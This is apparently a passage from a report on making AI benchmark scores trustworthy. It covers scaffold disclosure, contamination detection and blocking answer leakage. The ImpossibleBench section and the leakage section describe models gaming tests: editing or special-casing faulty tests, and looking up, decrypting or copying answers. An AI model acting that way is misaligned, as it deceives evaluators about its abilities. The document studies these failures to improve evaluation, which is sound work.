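*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gathers scores that make this a serious objection. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, and there is no good reason to treat one figure rather than the other as the network's real score. The scaffold can even change which of two models ranks higher. Adding a search assistant to otherwise identical software reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor, MiniMax 2.5. Choosing a plain scaffold doesn't solve the problem, because it may also suit one model better than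 another.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the objection describes products in use, where the customer gets the network and the scaffold together. They reply that people comparing models still need to isolate the model's contribution. Evaluators can do this by giving every model the same scaffold and disclosing it, as long as they claim the ranking holds only under that scaffold.

A claim that depends on stated conditions can still be informative. Water's boiling point depends on pressure, but anyone can check that water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure. Similarly, another evaluator can test, and perhaps refute, the claim that "GPT-6 Astra solves about 3% of these problems with this scaffold and this budget." The objection does defeat claims that mention no conditions. It is especially damaging to negative ones, because a failure shows only that the model did not do the task with the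 scaffolds tried, whereas a single genuine success shows that it can.

### A template for the claim

An evaluator can put the claim and its conditions into one sentence:

> [The model, the product, or the person with the model] achieved [score] on [tasks] with [scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts]. The evaluator ruled out the use of [contaminating resources] through [checks].

Everything except the score can go on paper before the run. For the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe in detail, the completed sentence would be:

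A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems using Epoch AI's published scaffold and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI ruled out existing solutions by choosing open problems and cutting off network access, and ruled out human guidance by letting the model work alone.

The least certain part of that sentence is "choosing open problems", because the website's "open" label has been wrong before. The risk is smaller here, since Bloom picked the problems himself and mathematicians have studied most of them for decades.

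A safety evaluation of hacking ability usually needs a best-performance claim, because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works. An invented example, with rules like those CAISI now uses, might read:

> Model X exploited the specified flaw on 3 of 15 test servers, using the best of five scaffolds and up to 20 attempts per task. All five scaffolds were tuned on separate practice tasks. The evaluator ruled out published exploits, flooding attacks and hints from staff by restricting web access, reviewing every transcript and logging all human messages.

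If Model X had scored 0 out of 15, we would know only that it failed with five scaffolds and 20 attempts. To call the model harmless, a developer would still have to argue that attackers were unlikely to build a better scaffold or make more attempts.

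## Writing tasks whose answers cannot be looked up or remembered

Evaluators have less to rule out afterwards if they choose tasks whose answers the model can't look up or remember. Several methods that publishers of human tests use have counterparts in AI evaluation.

### How test publishers protect their questions

The easiest protection is to test reasoning instead of facts. Scores on unsupervised tests rise mainly when people can find the answers online, and nobody can look up the missing shape in a pattern that a publisher drew last month. A friend can still solve the puzzle for the test-taker, though, and people can look up the answer once somebody posts it.

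A large item bank makes posted answers less useful, because each candidate gets a different selection of questions. Candidates can still pool the questions they remember, and together they soon cover a small bank. Sanz and colleagues based their simulations on eCat Listening, an English comprehension test with 95 items. Each simulated candidate answered 20 of them, so the average item appeared in 21% of tests, however the software picked the items.

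In adaptive selection, the software chooses each item according to the candidate's answers so far. The publisher first tries the items out on many people and fits a curve to each one. In the model behind eCat Listening, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates people just below that level from people just above it, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. After each answer, the software re-estimates θ and looks for the item that would tell it most about the candidate. Since all the items share one scale, two people can answer different questions and still get comparable scores.

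Candidates of similar ability would tend to get the same few excellent items, which would then leak first. Sanz and colleagues therefore had the software choose the first item from among the five most informative, the second from among the best four, and so on. From the fifth item onwards, it took the best. A stricter method is to cap exposure by pausing an item once a set share of candidates has seen it. This slows leaks but forces the software to use weaker items, and a small bank may not have enough items for a low cap. With 95 items and 20 per candidate, a 20% cap would be impossible to keep.

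Parallel forms apply the same idea to a whole test, so answers passed on from form A don't help someone who gets form B. In Sanz and colleagues' simulation, the ten-item supervised retest, which employers use to catch cheating, left out every item the candidate had already seen. If the item bank is small, the first test has already used the best items, so the retest is less precise.

Time limits, as in Glaze's speeded test, make searching costly but don't help against leaked questions, and none of these methods stops a stand-in.

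Time limits are a poor way to stop AI models from looking up or remembering answers. A model can read a web page in seconds, and it can recall a solution faster than it can work one out, so a tight limit may favour the model that remembers. Testing reasoning instead of facts also gives less protection with AI models, because a model can memorize a published proof just as it can memorize a date.

### Six protections for AI benchmarks

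Public tasks with published solutions can produce badly inflated scores. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) examines 22 models on part of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with solutions online. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% with no sign of a forbidden shortcut. The detected shortcuts added at most this 15-point difference, since some models, such as Opus 4.8, might have passed those tasks without them.

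Evaluators can write new tasks and keep them private. The industry consortium MLCommons does this for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models will assist with harms such as weapons and cyberattacks. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the people who supplied the prompts worked under strict non-disclosure rules, and MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve that no model has ever processed. The protection weakens as soon as an evaluator uses a prompt. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the prompt in plain text.

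Public tasks can also work if they are too new to be in the training data, but they soon become too old to test newer models. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, and its sixth version came out in April 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Every problem in the sixth version predates that cutoff by more than a year. Only problems from July and August would have been new to the model at its release, and two months of contests make a small sample. A new problem can also closely resemble an old one that the model has seen.

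A third method is to generate variants from a template, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan et al., 2025) does something similar with code, damaging functions in public projects for the model to repair. The undamaged functions are still public, however, so a model that remembers them has little left to work out. The same weakness affected a test by Endor Labs, a software security company, whose tasks were not generated from a template but also had public answers. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38, almost always because the model had memorized the published fix.

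Many benchmarks publish some tasks for practice and hold others back for the official score. The ARC-AGI series of visual puzzle benchmarks does this, including in its 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows why the split matters. It first stated that the company had trained only on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and it charted scores on the public test puzzles. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that the model had trained on the public test puzzles too. The new chart used a "semi-private" set on which the model had not trained. Those scores are much better evidence, but the model had still practised on the same type of puzzle, so they show less about its reasoning in general.

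A held-out set can also show when a model relies on a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), models work on machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the public data but not in the held-out data. A model that relies on the shortcut improves its public score without a matching gain on the held-out set.

Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary searches and makes them useless as training text. OpenAI distributes BrowseComp, its 2025 set of difficult web-search questions, in encrypted form. But it also has to supply the key so that others can run the test, and a model with a browser and a command line can use that key to decrypt the answers, as an evaluator would. *BAITBENCH* cites a 2026 Anthropic report of models locating encrypted answer sets.

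Benchmark authors can also put a marker string, often called a canary, in their files. Developers can search their training data for this long random code and remove any document that includes it. Terminal-Bench's task files contain a canary. The method depends on developers running the search, and it misses any copy posted without the code. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, an older benchmark with a marker string, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data.

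### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Evaluators can also make a task impossible to pass honestly while leaving a way to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that no program can both follow the written instructions and pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The "one-off" version of each task changes one test to expect a wrong answer, and the "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy that contradicts it.

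The model could read and edit the tests, but the prompt for the main results told it not to change them or tailor its code to them, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. A model that passed had therefore taken a shortcut that the instructions prohibited. Some models edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer it required, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text, which made two contradictory tests pass.

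Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. Zhong and colleagues checked the tests by running them on both the original programmers' fix and the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either one passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, according to the appendix of *ImpossibleBench*. Another 103 tasks per version came from LiveCodeBench, which lacks the standard solutions needed for this check.

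In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on the company's own impossible coding problems.

| Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
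| SWE-bench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | o3 | 39% |
| LiveCodeBench, both versions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, both versions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, both versions | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's own problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic's own problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |

Cheating rates from different sets of tasks are not comparable. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, so the table doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 cheats less than GPT-5. Harder tasks do not seem to explain the difference, since within SWE-bench the models cheated more on the tasks that were easier in their original form.

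The wording of the prompt matters at least as much. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. The model had to disobey one of these instructions, so "cheating" is a harsh word for choosing to pass the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

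Evaluators can't subtract a cheating rate from an ordinary score, because a model that cheats on an impossible task may solve the original honestly. The altered tasks measure only whether a model exploits the tests, so a low rate is not evidence about whether it looked up the answers or saw them in training. The rule that any pass proves a shortcut also has a small exception. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the few remaining passes seemed to come mostly from code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

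### Sealed exams

Several researchers have proposed exams that stay secret until the models have taken them and then become public. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe one called PeerBench in *Benchmarking is Broken* and have built a prototype.

In PeerBench, a contributor writes a test with its scoring code and first submits a hash of both, which is a short fingerprint computed from the files. Nobody can reconstruct the questions from the hash, but any change to the files would produce a different one, so the contributor can't swap questions after seeing the results. The server then runs the test on every registered model. At least three reviewers see small random samples of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. Tests are eventually retired, and the server publishes them with the models' answers. Contributors and reviewers put down deposits, which they can lose for misconduct.

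The weight of a test in a model's final score depends on its average rating and on the contributor's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × rating + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)).

The maximum is 2.0. A test rated 0 still gets a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more, which seems generous to established contributors. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change.

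Timing is a harder problem. Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest exam would use secret questions written before the models came out, test all the models at once and never reuse a question. Questions written later can favour or handicap a particular model. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam (2025), for example, kept only questions that five models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any model tested later. But synchronized exams make developers wait, and models that took different exams are hard to compare. The PeerBench prototype mainly scores models on request, so a company's new model may have trained on questions that its previous model received. The new model's first score is therefore provisional until PeerBench retires those questions.

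Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose testing models at an occasional event instead. The organizers would publish the rules and budgets in advance but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would commit to one version of their model before seeing any tasks, and the organizers would run every entry through the same scaffold. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, developers tested up to 27 private variants of a model and published only the best. Cruz and Aji criticize this practice, which committing in advance would prevent.

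The organizers would also publish a hash of the encrypted tasks beforehand, rerun every entry if they had to fix a scoring bug, and release the tasks and code afterwards. Cruz and Aji would report results separately for models the organizers run themselves and models on a developer's servers, because the organizers can't see whether a remote system has changed or is using hidden tools. They don't report testing the idea. A small event could also produce a ranking that mostly reflects which skills the committee happened to include.

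### Hiding the tasks and the model from each other

A sealed exam still exposes its tasks to any developer whose model runs on the developer's own servers. An evaluator could avoid this by running a copy of the model, but developers rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Trask and colleagues address both concerns with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its own memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. It also signs a hash of the software it is running, which outsiders can check. Their protocol has seven steps:

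1. The developer prepares the model and the evaluator prepares the tasks, each with the code to run them.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the tasks.
5. Both upload the real material, and may black out secret parts of their code.
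6. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever of them they agreed should have it.

In the pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. This was a big step towards practical use, because a 2024 trial of the underlying technology had used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

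The pilot still required some trust in Google, where many of the paper's authors work. Rewriting all of the model's code with public components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the enclave's report. Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

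### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct tasks they can't see. Cruz and Aji describe a cleanup of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The faulty questions had hidden this difference, and researchers could find those questions because they were public. With a permanently secret benchmark, everyone has to trust the owner's checking. PeerBench and the Olympiad would allow outside checks, but only after the scores had come out. An enclave doesn't help, because it hides the tasks from everyone except the evaluator.

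Using fresh tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new model scores 60% on this year's tasks and an older one scored 50% on last year's, the new model may be better or the tasks may be easier. Test publishers can place new questions on a common scale because thousands of people try them out, but AI evaluators have far fewer models to calibrate with. They can repeat some old tasks in each round to link the scores, but those tasks are the most likely to have leaked. They can also run the older model on the new tasks if its developer still offers it.

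The risk of exposing tasks to a model depends on where the model runs. If its weights are public, an evaluator can test it privately and reuse the tasks. For a proprietary model, a contract can forbid the developer from storing the prompts, but Trask and colleagues warn that prompts could still leak into later training by accident. Without an enclave, a cautious evaluator treats a task as used up for a developer's future models once one of that developer's models has received it.

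## Checking whether the model saw the tasks in training

Most published scores still come from public tasks, so evaluators often have to find out afterwards whether a model trained on those tasks. Even if it did, the training may not have raised its score. Reports of contamination often merge these two questions, which need different evidence.

### Exposure and its effect on the score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that deliberately included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. But even a single copy made the models better at predicting the wording of the test, so a sensitive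 detector could find exposure that had not raised the score.

The models that had seen the problems in training got their high scores from memory. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, these models did no better than the others. The largest model tested had only 344 million weights, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so commercial models, which are far larger, may need fewer copies to gain as much.

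*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in larger models. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was right, so an unexposed model could only guess. Singh then trained pairs of copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and still raised it when Singh reworded the tasks. These figures can't be used to estimate the gain in commercial models, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times and applied the extra training at less than half strength.

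Rewording the tasks removed the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but not in Singh's, probably because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorized whole solutions, while Singh's had learned one short fact per task, which is useful however the question is worded. In programming tasks, such a fact can be the name of a function.

### Four ways to detect exposure

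All four of the main detection methods predate 2025.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Why it can miss exposure | Why it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for text from the test | The training data | The training data contains a paraphrase or translation | The test quotes a common source, such as Wikipedia |
| Ask the model to complete or recite a task | Ordinary access to the model | The model learned from the task but can't recite it | The text is easy to guess, or the prompt gives it away |
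| Compare the test's published order with shuffled orders | The probabilities the model assigns to text | The model saw only one copy, or saw the tasks in another order | The published order isn't arbitrary |
| Look for a planted marker | The training data or access to the model | The copy the model saw had no marker | Other texts quote the marker |

Searching the training data for overlapping text is the most direct method, but usually only the developer can do it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers' filters can fail because of bugs and often cover only selected benchmarks, and that outsiders have to trust the results.

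A developer that finds overlap can compare scores on overlapping and clean questions. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a version of this check adapted from the Llama models. It sorts the questions into four overlapping groups by how much of their text appears in the training data, and it concludes that contamination helped only if all four groups score more than two standard errors from what chance would predict. This rule is lenient, because a single group within two standard errors is enough to clear the model. The comparison can also mislead if the questions that people copy most often are unusually easy or hard. The score on the clean questions is more informative. The larger HRM-Text model scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, that had no overlap with the training data.

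When a model recites a task, the evaluator has to ask how well it could have guessed. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models the name of a psychological questionnaire and an item number, and asked for the item's wording. The answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items, where 1 is a perfect match. A generic description of the trait each item measures scored 0.32, so the models' average is not evidence that they remembered the wording. Asking for a missing keyword gave clearer results for some models. GPT-5 supplied the right word for 79% of items, against an average of 39%.

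A model that can't recite a text may still have trained on it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tried several detectors on 11 open models whose training data is known. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to something the model has seen than to something it hasn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Their own method reached 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a recitation test. They asked each model for one word, or part of a word, at a time, with and without other passages from the same dataset as context. Extra passages help a model predict unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with its predictions of text it has memorized. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences between old and new text may explain some of this success. Lau and colleagues also tried the method on commercial models but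 treated those results as mainly exploratory.

Oren and colleagues' order test relies on the arbitrary order of the questions in many benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and a model that trained on the published file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to others. Suppose a benchmark has four questions, which can appear in 24 orders. If a model did not train on the file, the published order has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%, of being the most probable.

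Real benchmarks have far too many possible orders to try, so the evaluator takes a random sample of *m* shuffles and counts the number, *k*, that the model finds more probable than the published order. The *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With 19 shuffles, *p* is 0.05 if none is more probable than the published order and 0.20 if three are. With *m* shuffles, *p* can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues' improved version splits the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions and shuffles within each group. The invented example below has five groups. Its figures are logarithms of probabilities, so less negative means more probable.

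| Group | Published order | Average of shuffled orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −210.0 | −212.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −198.0 | −199.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −225.0 | −228.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −204.0 | −205.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −217.0 | −219.5 | 2.5 |

The average difference is 2.0 and its standard error is 0.35. A *t*-test on these five differences gives *p* ≈ 0.002, which is good evidence that the model saw the file.

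Oren and colleagues checked the test by adding ten benchmarks to the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. The test detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it became reliable once a benchmark appeared about four times.

The order test raises false alarms when neighbouring questions are related. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reports that the test flagged several multilingual benchmarks in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. One of them, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. Any model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together, whether or not it has seen the file. Outsiders also can't run the test on most leading models today because, as Lau and colleagues note, commercial services reveal few or none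 of the probabilities it needs.

Benchmark developers can avoid the false alarms by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The random order works much like a planted marker. If a model can recite a benchmark's marker, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it, though not necessarily on the tasks. Failure to recite the marker is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the tasks, because the training data may include unmarked copies of them.

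### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Older detectors mostly look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, because training on a text raises its probability. Leading models now also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and this can hide the evidence these detectors look for.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on worked solutions, including solutions to half the questions from six benchmarks. It scored 8.8 points higher on average than after similar training without those questions. The best of ten detectors then had an AUC of 0.89, and a simpler one that uses only the probability of the text had 0.75. After a short period of reinforcement learning on other problems, their AUCs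 fell to 0.80 and 0.61. The model still scored 5.0 points higher than one trained in both stages without the benchmark questions.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the concealment to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler detector lost only about 2 of the 14 points. They also gave finished reasoning models a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose by nearly 12 points, yet almost all the detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen, so confidence no longer distinguished the questions they had seen.

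A model can also see benchmark questions during reinforcement learning, if the developer uses them as practice problems. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that older detectors performed close to chance in this case. Its alternative is to prompt the model for a solution and then for a different one, and compare how uncertain the model is at each step, since a model tends to repeat itself on problems it has practised. This method reached an average AUC of only 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. However, Wang and colleagues found that exposure at this stage alone did not significantly change scores, though their training runs were much shorter than those of AI companies.

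Lau and colleagues report that their own signal largely survives later training. But they tested it after ordinary fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and those tests don't show that it would survive the kind of reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues studied.

Limited access also makes small benchmarks hard to check. The detector in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) needs 50 to 100 questions if the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, and 200 to 500 if the evaluator can only grade its answers. If the correct answers are secret too, it needs about 1,000. AIME, a mathematics contest that many developers use as a benchmark, has only 30 questions a year.

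### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that programmers selected from the original SWE-bench as fair and solvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published in February, that led the company to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

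To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, correct fix and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to produce details GPT-5 had not supplied. It could change its approach after each reply, and could also write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

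| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of the description | The exact condition added by the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and the subject of the change | The file, the method, a comment word for word and the code that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the description, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers |

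The Gemini example is the most convincing because an ID number reveals almost nothing. The Opus example is weaker because the comment and code Opus quoted were in the project before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from an older version of the software.

OpenAI published examples but no rates. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from a similar exercise, in which people revealed each task description to a model piece by piece. Each model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project could guess. The models recalled part of the actual fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks, which is a safer minimum estimate of exposure to the answers.

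### How flawed tests reward memory

OpenAI also had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task asked for an improvement to pylint, a program that checks code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description from the mathematics library SymPy covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had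 other faults.

A programmer who has only the description can pass such a task by luck, but a model that has memorized the original fix can meet the hidden requirement by reproducing it. Flawed tests therefore raise the scores of models that memorized the fixes, and passing them is unusually direct evidence of memorization, because skill alone is unlikely to produce the right name. If memorization explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's near-impossible solutions, it added 6.2 points on those tasks alone. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and memorization may have helped on other tasks too.

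For ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of familiarity by disguising the software projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, and rearranged or rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 points (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) to 14.4 points (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). The Gemini figure comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

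The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring, but it is based on only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop here would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could have masked.

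Renaming files and functions caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the descriptions made almost no difference. Much of the model's advantage may therefore come from knowing the projects well, as an experienced Django programmer does, rather than from remembering particular fixes. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the score is used to claim, since familiarity probably wouldn't help as much with a company's private code.

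OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When OpenAI tested it for contamination, it found some there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Models released since then may have been trained on more of the benchmark.

### The argument from low early scores

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that the benchmark is invalid because models trained on public answers. Press points out that scores were close to 0% at first and takes this to show that models don't memorize the answers.

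The low early scores show that publishing the answers isn't enough to produce a high score. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that up to ten copies of a test barely helped their models. But memory could contribute to scores now, because more copies of a benchmark's tasks appear online once it becomes popular, and larger models get more out of each copy. A model still needs skill to use what it remembers, because it has to find the right file and make the change correctly.

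OpenAI showed that some later models can recite fixes, so they must have memorized some answers. Press is right that memory alone doesn't explain the rise in scores, but wrong if the argument is that memory plays no part. Chen and colleagues' results support the view that memory explains only part of the scores, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 6 points lower when the tasks were disguised but still solved 66.8% of them.

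### What a positive or negative result supports

A positive result can be close to proof of exposure if the model recites something it could hardly have guessed, or if a properly shuffled benchmark fails the order test by a wide margin. Other positive results need more caution. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three statistical detectors on 25 models, and they were right in only 201 of 335 cases. One raised false alarms when the suspect questions differed in style from the comparison set. Another could not reliably distinguish a benchmark's training questions from its test questions, so a developer that had legitimately used the training questions could be wrongly suspected of using the test questions.

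If a model is known to have seen the tasks in training, an evaluator can't rule out that this raised its score. The evaluator needs to estimate the size of the effect separately, for example by testing the model on disguised versions of the tasks or on new ones.

A negative result is only as good as the detector's chance of finding exposure. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that an audit would find 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

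smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

Here *m* is the number of questions, and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For 500 questions and an *e* of 0.5, the formula gives about 22%. Smaller shares are easier to miss. By the same calculation, a developer that had trained on a tenth of the benchmark would pass the audit about 70% of the time. If the model would otherwise have failed all those questions, the training could inflate its score by 10 points. The formula is approximate. In Shihab and colleagues' trials, it gave the wrong number of questions in all nine cases where they tested it directly, and they recommend simulating the audit instead.

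To estimate *e*, an evaluator needs questions that the model is known to have seen and comparable ones that it hasn't. Outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model. Without them, failing to find contamination is very weak evidence that there was none, especially for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for calling a benchmark uncontaminated. If the developer won't provide them, the best substitute is tasks written after the model's training data cutoff.

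## Controlling what the model can reach during the test

An evaluator can't remove an answer that a model memorized in training, but can usually stop the model from finding one during the test. Answers leak mainly through the public web, later versions of the same code, files left in the test environment, and the grader. Evaluators often leave at least one of these routes open. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of benchmarks in which models repair security flaws, found none that blocked network access.

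### How answers leak

The web is the most obvious route, because many benchmarks consist of problems that people have already solved and written about. When CAISI searched its old test records, it found three cases where GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge using a published solution, and one where o3 did. Some websites, such as Hugging Face, also host the benchmarks themselves, including the answers. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark questions, and the models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face. Disguising where a task came from gives limited protection. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether models can update software documentation, masked the identity of each project, but an audit of an early version found that 31% of runs had still retrieved the original change.

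Tasks made from old bugs also leak their answers, because every later version of the software contains the fix. In CAISI's tests, o3 read the current code on GitHub and downloaded the latest release through a package manager, the standard tool for installing software. Evaluators who block the web often leave package managers working.

The test environment may also contain the answer. A project's stored history can include the later change that fixed the bug, and CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left within their reach. In the *DoGBench* audit, agents copied from other agents' earlier attempts in 6% of runs, which they could do because they shared a machine. Ordinary files can also give the model a clue. Jain describes a task in which the installed copy of a program was newer than the version with the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug,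 inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and searched for the fix.

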